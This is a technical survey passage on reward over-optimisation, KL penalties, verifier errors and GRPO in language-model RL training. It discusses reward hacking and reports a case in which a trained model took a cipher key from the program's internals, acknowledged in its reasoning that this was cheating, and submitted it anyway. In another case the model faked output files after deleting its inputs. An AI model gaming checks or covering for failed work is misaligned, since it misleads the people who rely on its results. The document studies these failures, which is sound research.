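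Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, but the gold reward at that KL didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary proxy reward produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent disagreement, because a run with no penalty and no early stopping can end far past the peak in gold reward. The penalty then improves the final policy even if it doesn't raise the best gold reward available at each KL. The same paper fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic,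 so that it avoids overestimating unfamiliar answers, and reports that PPO then needs no KL penalty. This suggests that the penalty mainly compensated for inflated scores in the ordinary run.

### How much KL a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, and that with fewer than about 2,000 their reward models barely beat chance, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

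√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL budget and the number of comparisons sets the limit, so increasing only the other doesn't help.

The proof uses a simplified world with a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. The reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their rewards, and the trained policy can use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its gain then satisfies

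gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The KL part of this ceiling is the bound σ√(2K) from the previous section. The data part depends on how many answers were compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at the average. So the policy can at best find the highest-reward compared answer that suits the prompt. About 2pM of the compared answers suit it, and the highest of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Setting N = 2pM gives the data part, σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

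The other half of the proof shows that a policy can get close to this ceiling. Take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, draw up to e^K of the relevant answers at random and choose the one that ranks highest. Choosing one of s equally likely answers costs at most ln s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large budgets its gain approaches

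σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))})

Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, because the policy can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and with enough comparisons the errors average out.

If the gain is proportional to √ln M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 11%, because √ln M rises from 3.21 to 3.55. Starting from 600 comparisons, the same tenfold increase adds 17%. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, which turns 600 comparisons into 130 billion. Each tenfold increase also supports about 2.3 more nats of KL, since the useful budget grows with ln M. Developers can't calculate the budget itself from the law, because nobody knows p for a real model. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 13.3 nats if every answer in the pool is relevant and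 8.7 if only 1% are.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family as the gold reward. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

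With noise-free labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks, for every proxy size and for both best-of-n and tilting. Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead changed about a third of them and lowered the figure to 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a linear fit in √M explained only 80% of the variation, and one in M explained 57%.

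The evidence against plain log M is weaker. Log M explained 99.0% for that smallest proxy, against 99.2% for √log M, and did very slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount under log M, while under √log M the step from 30,000 to 300,000 is still 81% as large as the step from 600 to 6,000. The paired tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. The experiments therefore firmly establish that growth is very slow, but give weaker support for the square root.

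The experiments also leave some gaps. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together. They reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a policy, and used another reward model in place of human judgement. The peaks test how the law depends on data, since each proxy was measured at its best KL, up to a limit of about 8 nats for best-of-n.

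The theory also describes how high the over-optimisation curve rises better than it describes the fall that follows. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and it gives an average score to any answer that was not compared. Optimising this proxy too hard stops raising the gold reward but does not lower it. For the gold reward to fall, as it does in real experiments, the reward model must give high scores to some unfamiliar answers, as in the three-answer example.

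### Proxy error, β and averaging reward models

A short calculation shows how much the KL coefficient magnifies such mistakes. Write the proxy as the gold reward plus an error. Tilting by the proxy is then the same as tilting by the gold reward first and by the error second:

policy trained on the proxy ∝ policy trained on the gold reward × exp(error/β)

In the three-answer example, the flawed answer's error is 3. With β = 1, the error multiplies the answer's weight by 20. With β = 0.1, the error multiplies the weight by about ten trillion. This is more than enough to outweigh the answer's rarity and low gold reward.

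Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for the gold reward lost by optimising the proxy, and a limit on that loss:

loss ≤ C(β) × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

Both statistics are computed over the reference model's answers, and the factor C(β) grows rapidly as β falls. The paper presents this as an explanation of why aggressive training against a proxy leads to over-optimisation.

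It explains the risk, but the actual loss doesn't have to grow when the limit does. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with gold rewards of 1 and 0, and a proxy that scores them 0.5 and 0. The loss is 0.11 at β = 1 but under 0.01 at β = 0.1, because the policies trained on the gold and proxy rewards then both choose the better answer almost every time. A small β is dangerous when the proxy scores a bad answer highest. If the proxy ranks the answers correctly and only gets the size of the gaps wrong, a small β can reduce the loss.

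The limit also gives a reason to average the scores of several reward models. If n models have independent errors that are zero on average, averaging their scores divides both the root-mean-square error and the limit on the loss by √n. Four models would therefore halve the limit.

This assumption is strong because reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, for example if the labellers all preferred longer answers. If half of each model's error variance is shared, averaging ten models reduces the root-mean-square error by only 26%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) similarly reports that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but correlated errors can persist. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work and suggest collecting data on how strongly people prefer one answer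 to another, which would help to determine what simple choices leave uncertain.

Another approach steers training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links reward accuracy to flatness, meaning that small changes in the policy's parameters have little effect on the objective. In its RLHF experiments, the reward model's accuracy correlated with the size of the gradient, and penalising large gradients led to higher GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty did.

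### When a KL penalty cannot help

Even a very tight KL limit gives no protection against heavy-tailed reward errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

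Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ (for t above 1). The reference model produces an answer that the proxy overrates by more than 1,000 points once in a billion attempts. Consider a policy that produces such answers once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The extreme answers raise the average proxy reward by about 1.5, while the KL is only 0.013 nats. With Gaussian errors of the same standard deviation, the same gain would require a KL of 1.5 nats.

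The trick needs less KL as the errors become larger and rarer. A policy that produces errors above a million points once in a million attempts gains the same 1.5 at a KL of 0.00003 nats. In both cases almost all the answers are unchanged, so the gold reward hardly moves. KL is an average over the policy's answers, so an answer that appears once in a million attempts adds almost nothing to it, however much more likely that answer has become.

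Kwa and colleagues show that with lighter tails, a small KL allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without bound as β shrinks, so there is no over-optimisation.

Their tests suggest that real reward models have light tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

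If the tails are light, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality, because the features that inflate a score, such as empty confidence, may also make the answer worse. In the three-answer example, the gold reward collapses even though the scores are bounded and so can't have heavy tails. Even errors that average to zero at every level of quality can stop the gold reward from improving. If the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones, selecting for extremely high scores finds ordinary answers that were overrated by chance. Heavy tails are sufficient for a KL penalty to fail, but over-optimisation can happen without them.

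The theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. An answer that appears once in a billion samples will almost never turn up in a training batch. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward to rule the problem out, but note that clipping the reward is harmful where extreme outcomes matter, as in a program that trades stocks.

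To address this, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. KL averages the log-ratios, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so one enormous ratio can dominate it. It is 6.9 and 13.8 nats for the two policies above, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty and the loophole is closed.

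Limiting this divergence provably keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as the example's 1/t³, but for order 2 a simpler inequality does, because the variance is finite. The optimal policy with order 2 gives each answer a weight that grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas under KL the weight grows exponentially. Answers below the threshold get zero weight, which may reduce the variety of answers. Best-of-n doesn't need this limit, because drawing only n samples restricts how far even a heavy-tailed score can rise.

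Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used a small reward model for the proxy reward and a stronger one, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the gold reward. Since ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of the answers but makes outliers much more extreme. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

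The result supports the mechanism, but the heavy tails were artificial, so it doesn't show that developers need the remedy today. The comparison also somewhat favours the higher orders. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient throughout, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence and grows with the order. Raising the order therefore strengthened the penalty as well as changing its form, and the extra strength may explain some of the stability.

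### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They tried seven values of β with each method and used GPT-4 as a judge to measure how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

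Win rates for all three methods rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with loose KL limits often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. When win rate replaced gold reward in the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve, the curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

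According to Rafailov and colleagues, the problem arises because many different policies can fit the preference data equally well. For example, suppose the reference model gives three answers to a prompt equal probability, and the data contain two labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking it below. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 achieve that, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which put nearly all the probability on an answer no labeller saw. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

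This same gap in the data also leaves a reward model's scores undetermined between groups of answers. With a separate reward model, a wrong score does harm only once the policy samples the answer and training reinforces it. In DPO, the implicit score is the policy's own log-ratio, so any error in it is already a change in what the model writes. Standard checks may also miss the problem. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit score ranked preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate.

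## Does training on verifiable rewards still need a KL penalty?

Most recent recipes for verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty. The usual argument has two parts. A reward model's score is a proxy that training can over-optimise, whereas a correct label is what the developers wanted, so earning it more often can only help. The penalty also slows learning by holding the policy near a reference model that is worse at the task. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a session of his post-training course, broadly agrees with the first part and adds that the Tülu 3 models learned mathematics without getting worse at other things. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to run on every answer.

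The argument doesn't address the penalty's other two purposes, which were to preserve some randomness and to keep the text coherent.

### How the penalty disappeared

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made this kind of training widely known in January 2025, still had a KL term in its objective, according to Lambert. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe published that March, removed the term from GRPO. It also raised the limit on how far one update can increase a token's probability, and trained only on prompts where the sampled answers included both passes and failures. In July, *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, followed DAPO in dropping the KL term, and Shopee's *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) did the same in August.

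The largest open-weight models also train without a KL penalty. *GLM-5* (February 2026) removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July. Lambert notes that the report never mentions KL in the reinforcement-learning objective, and says in *Lecture 10* that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 don't even have a reference policy.

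This history shows what developers prefer, but it is weak evidence about the penalty's effect because most of these recipes changed several things at once. The Compass-Thinker report states that numerous experiments have shown training stays stable without the penalty, but it includes no run with the penalty for comparison. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that an unpenalised policy may drift far enough from the reference model to write incoherent or irrelevant text.

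Such drift does not always occur. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open pretrained model, with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. A pass-or-fail reward gives some reason to expect this. Once the policy's answers to a prompt all pass, that prompt no longer affects GRPO's updates. A learned reward model usually still scores two good answers differently, so the prompt keeps affecting the updates.

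### Does the penalty slow learning?

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of good and bad answers. If the KL penalty applies only to the overall success rate, it pulls the log-odds of success back towards the reference model's, at a speed of β times the gap between the two.

Suppose the reward raises the log-odds of success at a constant rate of 1. Going from 10% to 90% success raises them by 4.39. With β = 0.005, the KL penalty reduces the rate by only 0.022 by the end, and the increase takes about 1% longer than it would with no penalty. With β = 0.1, it takes 32% longer. With β = 0.228, the penalty would cancel the reward's effect at 90%, so the policy would approach that level without reaching it. Developers mostly used small penalties, so on this account the penalties should hardly have mattered.

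The usual penalty applies to the full KL divergence, so it also penalizes changes in how the policy writes its answers. A model that learns to reason at length, check its work and backtrack changes many tokens. If the KL divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, it totals 200 nats over a 4,000-token answer. Even with β = 0.005, the penalty is then 1, equal to the whole reward for a correct answer. The penalty is therefore more likely to slow learning when the policy needs a new way to solve problems than when it only needs to produce its existing good answers more often.

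Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *TMAX*, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. The model types commands and reads the output, often for more than 20 turns. Tests of the result determine the reward, which for some tasks can also fall between 0 and 1. The main experiments trained Qwen3.5 9B on 14,600 synthetic tasks.

Ivison and colleagues' training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward. They report no scores or coefficient for this trial, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Their final recipe omitted the KL penalty (β = 0) and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of difficult terminal tasks, from 16.1% to 28.8%.

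The result supports the claim that the penalty holds back learning, but it also shows that training on verifiable rewards can fail badly without any safeguard. Ivison and colleagues trace much of the instability to a kind of drift that has little to do with the reference model.

### Limiting drift from the model that wrote the samples

In each round, one copy of the policy generates answers and another is trained on them. To correct for differences between the copies, the update weights each token by its probability under the copy being trained divided by its probability under the copy that sampled it. If the copies become too different, these ratios become unreliable and the update can make the policy worse.

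The probabilities used in sampling and training differ for two reasons. The generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical parameters. Large systems also keep generating answers while the parameters change, so samples can come from an older version of the model. Long tasks seem to make the mismatch worse. In the terminal experiments, instability increased after 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

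GLM-5 was an extreme case. The model has a component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. When the selection code could give different results for the same input, performance dropped drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. Switching to deterministic code solved the problem.

PPO and GRPO already limit drift from the sampling model by clipping the ratio of the current model's token probability to the sampling model's, typically to within about 20% of 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPPO, which instead limits an estimated divergence between the two models. In the simplest version, the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If that change exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it, the token contributes nothing to the update. Ivison and colleagues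 used DPPO with a threshold of 0.1.

The two limits treat rare and common tokens very differently:

| Token's probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Absolute change | Ratio limit of 20% | DPPO limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.002 | Blocks further increase | Allows it |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Allows further decrease | Blocks it |

The first change hardly affects what the model writes, while the second affects one sample in seven. In the terminal experiments, training collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 also helped, as did computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

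GLM-5 uses a related filter called IcePop, which compares the probabilities that the training and generation software give a token for the same parameters, and drops the token if one is more than twice the other. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO's cut-off is abrupt and does nothing to bring a token back within the limit once it has exceeded it. Its method, DRPO, gradually weakens updates that move the policy away from the sampling model and strengthens those that move it back.

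These limits, like PPO's clipping, don't keep the policy close to where training started, because small changes can add up over many rounds. They make training stable, but they can't replace a KL penalty for protecting the variety of the model's outputs or its other abilities.

GLM-5's developers found that training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, so they added a final stage in which checkpoints from previous stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this advantage equals the negative of the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. A KL term therefore returns in the final stage, but it pulls the policy towards models that have already learned the relevant skills.

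### When the label is wrong

The claim that a label can't be over-optimised depends on the label being correct. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, its errors matter more when the policy rarely succeeds, because a larger share of the rewarded answers are then wrong.

| True success rate | Answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
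| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

The verifier's false positives do little harm on easy prompts, but when the policy solves a prompt only once in a hundred attempts, five out of six rewards go to wrong answers. Developers most want the policy to learn on these hard prompts.

If the errors are random, training still favors correct answers on average. A wrong answer earns 0.05 on average and a correct one earns 1, so the gap shrinks only from 1 to 0.95. Individual updates are much less reliable, though. With a true success rate of 0.1% and eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of groups contain a correct answer, but about 34% contain a wrong answer that passes. DAPO keeps only groups with both passes and failures, so it keeps such a prompt about a third of the time, nearly always because a wrong answer passed.

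Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce them. For example, a program that stores the three expected outputs would always pass the Fibonacci tests from the first section. If the reference model solves a prompt properly 1% of the time and writes an exploit like this in 5% of its other attempts, the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to answers that pass, would score 100% on the tests but solve the problem properly only 17% of the time.

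Even so, 17% is better than 1%. A pass-or-fail label can't rank the exploit above a real solution, so the optimal policy raises the probability of both by the same factor, and true accuracy never falls below its starting level. With a learned reward model, true accuracy can fall, because the model can score a flawed answer above a good one, as in the three-answer example of the previous section.

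Real training may not find that optimal policy. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always uses the exploit earns the same reward as one that always solves the problem. The exploit may also be easier to learn, because one trick can work on thousands of prompts while each real solution is different. True accuracy could then fall to zero while the policy earns the maximum reward.

A KL penalty is a poor defence against this. In the example, always using the exploit requires a KL divergence of at least 3.0 nats, and always solving the problem requires at least 4.6. The penalty is therefore smaller for the exploit, which the reference model already writes more often. It is smaller for the real solution only if the reference model writes exploits less often than solutions. Always using an exploit that the reference model writes once in a million attempts requires 13.8 nats, but with β = 0.005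 that lowers the objective by just 0.07. On a prompt that the policy can't solve, using the exploit still gives a much higher objective than failing. Developers would do better to fix the test.

Checkers also reject correct answers. If a program accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", the policy can easily learn the accepted format. A wrong answer key does more harm, because every correct answer fails and only the matching wrong answer earns the reward. Shopee's team found bugs in Math-Verify, a widely used library for comparing mathematical answers. They wrote their own checker and removed training problems that it couldn't verify.

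*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based programs for checking mathematical answers often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, and that this became a bigger problem as the policy improved. Language models used as checkers recognised more formats, but policies learned to write patterns that caused these checkers to accept wrong answers. Some current recipes run this risk. For example, GLM-5's pass-or-fail labels for reasoning tasks come partly from judge models.

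### Weak tests in a real training set

A later revision of the TMAX paper gives an idea of how common weak tests can be. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to classify the problems in all 14,601 of their original tasks.

| Judge's label | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too weak, so a model can pass without finishing the task | 76.4% |
| Answer or tests visible to the model from the start | 10.9% |
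| No problem found | 7.7% |
| Instructions and tests contradict each other | 3.0% |
| Other problems | 2.0% |

These figures rely on one model's judgement, and they count opportunities to pass undeservedly, not how often the policy exploited them. Training on the original tasks also produced the improvement on Terminal-Bench, which has its own tests, so weak tests in training evidently didn't prevent real progress. Ivison and colleagues nevertheless had GPT-5.6 Sol repair 12,440 of the tasks, and they dropped another 1,036.

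In their original recipe, they didn't check in advance that each task was solvable. They relied instead on training ignoring any prompt on which every attempt fails, which took less work. This filters out impossible tasks only if the tests are sound. If a weak test lets an attempt pass, the impossible task stays in training and rewards only exploits.

A light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 found two clear attempts to get around a task. In one, the model was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the program's internals. It described this as cheating in its written reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The check didn't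 cover the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training caused the behaviour.

### Gains from random and wrong labels

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on random labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by about 21 percentage points. This was unexpected because a random label contains no information about the answer, so GRPO's advantages should average out to zero and the policy should learn nothing. Accuracy rose by about 24 points when answers were rewarded for matching an incorrect key, and by about 29 with correct labels. Random and incorrect labels often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

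Shao and colleagues link the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code in its reasoning without running it. About 65% of its answers contained code before training and more than 90% did afterwards, and for this model, answers with code were more often correct.

They suggest that clipping made random rewards reinforce the model's existing habits. With a 20% limit on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Random rewards push both kinds of token up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens. Common behaviour therefore gradually becomes more common, which helps if that behaviour is good.

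*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised, only correct labels gave steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since training could strengthen both a useful habit and the recall of memorised answers.

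A higher score on an old benchmark doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the labels. Compass-Thinker started from the same Qwen model, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 69.0% to 82.9% without a KL penalty, but some of that gain might have appeared even with useless labels. A fair test of the penalty would compare runs that differ only in its coefficient, β, on questions written after the model's pretraining.

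## Does a graded score teach more than a right-or-wrong label?

A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, while a reward model almost always gives each one a different score. The extra detail could be useful because a score might show which of eight failed attempts came closest to a solution, or which of eight correct explanations is clearest. But some of the differences come from labellers' habits or the reward model's errors, and the training algorithm treats these the same as real differences in quality. Whether the detail helps also depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

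### How GRPO uses a right-or-wrong label

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage pushes the answer's log-probability up and a negative one pushes it down, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the calculation needs only the group's success rate p. The average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the advantages are

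correct answer: (1 − p) / √(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

wrong answer: (0 − p) / √(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p))

For a group of eight, these formulas give:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
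| 0 or 8 | none | none | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. The positive and negative advantages always sum to zero, and in a group with both right and wrong answers, the total on each side varies by a factor of only 1.51.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which prompts matter most. A small increase in a prompt's success rate p counts 1/√(p(1−p)) times as much as it would if GRPO maximised the average reward. An extra percentage point counts about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% or 99% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. Integrating this weight over p gives 2 arcsin √p, which *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives, up to a constant factor, as GRPO's effective objective for large groups. This function always increases with p, so perfect accuracy still maximises it.

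Random errors in the labels weaken this signal. According to *Rate or Fate?*, the gap between a good answer's advantage and a bad one's is on average J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the labels and J is 1 minus the sum of the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. A checker that passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.85. At J = 0, the labels are no better than chance and the signal vanishes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates and adjusts the updates for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

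### How the success rate changes from round to round

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where repeated GRPO updates lead when the objective includes a KL penalty. The analysis ignores GRPO's limit on step size and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for the advantages from the previous round. That policy is again a tilted version of the reference model. A correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by √((1−p)/p) + √(p/(1−p)), which simplifies to 1/√(p(1−p)). The result is

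new odds of success = reference odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1−p))))

where p is the previous round's success rate.

With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the corresponding factor was exp(1/β). Since √(p(1−p)) is at most 1/2, GRPO's factor is at least exp(2/β). The same β therefore restrains GRPO at most half as strongly, and much less when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail.

If β = 1 and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the formula takes the success rate from 10% to 76%, then to 53%, and then to about 45%, a fixed point that further rounds leave unchanged. The rate overshoots because correct answers are rare at first, so each has an advantage of 3, compared with 1.1 at the end. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the reference model's success rate. This follows from the formula because the exponential factor is always greater than 1. However, some runs never reach a fixed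 point. For example, with β = 5 and a reference success rate of 0.1%, the predicted rate keeps jumping up and down.

With a more typical β of 0.1, the factor is at least exp(20), or about 485 million, so the formula predicts almost perfect accuracy after a single round on nearly any prompt that the reference model can solve at all. Mroueh used this β to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. One pass through the training set raised the average success rate on the test questions from 21% to 37.5%. The formula predicts the size of the gain poorly because real updates take much smaller steps than the theory assumes and the model never trained on the test questions. Success rates hardly moved on questions that the reference model never solved, which fits the formula's predictions better.

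### How GRPO uses a graded score

Suppose a reward model scores eight equally correct answers from 2.00 to 2.07 in steps of 0.01. A verifier would give all eight the same reward, so they would produce no update. The reward model's scores have an average of 2.035 and a standard deviation of 0.023. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.53, −1.09, −0.65, −0.22, 0.22, 0.65, 1.09 and 1.53. The positive advantages add up to 3.49, slightly more than for a group of eight with two correct answers under right-or-wrong scoring.

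Scores of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If seven answers scored 2.00 and the eighth scored 2.01, the eighth would get an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer under a binary reward. With only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so GRPO learns which answer scored higher but not by how much.

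The problem is worst when the scores are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise in a prompt's update, with a squared error inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to make recommendations, and rewarded each suggested item by the share of 40 people who had named it. An item named by one person could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled for length, so they treat the amplification as a worst case.

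One remedy is to subtract the average but skip the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change had little effect in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, which is consistent with the nearly constant pushes in the first table.

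Removing the division can also backfire. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, average accuracy fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. The division can evidently help a model learn from small differences when those differences are real.

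### Does more variance in the reward speed up learning?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that small T5 language models learned best from moderately accurate reward models, and worse from the most accurate ones. The researchers suspected that overfitting was the cause. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation based on reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers.

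Reward-model accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them. A model that gives the best, middle and worst of three answers scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 ranks every pair correctly. A second model that gives them 1, 0 and 0.01 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. But if the policy produces each answer equally often, the second model's reward variance is about 3,300 times as large, and it separates the best answer from the others much more clearly.

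Without division by the standard deviation, each answer's push is proportional to the difference between its reward and the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the pushes are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

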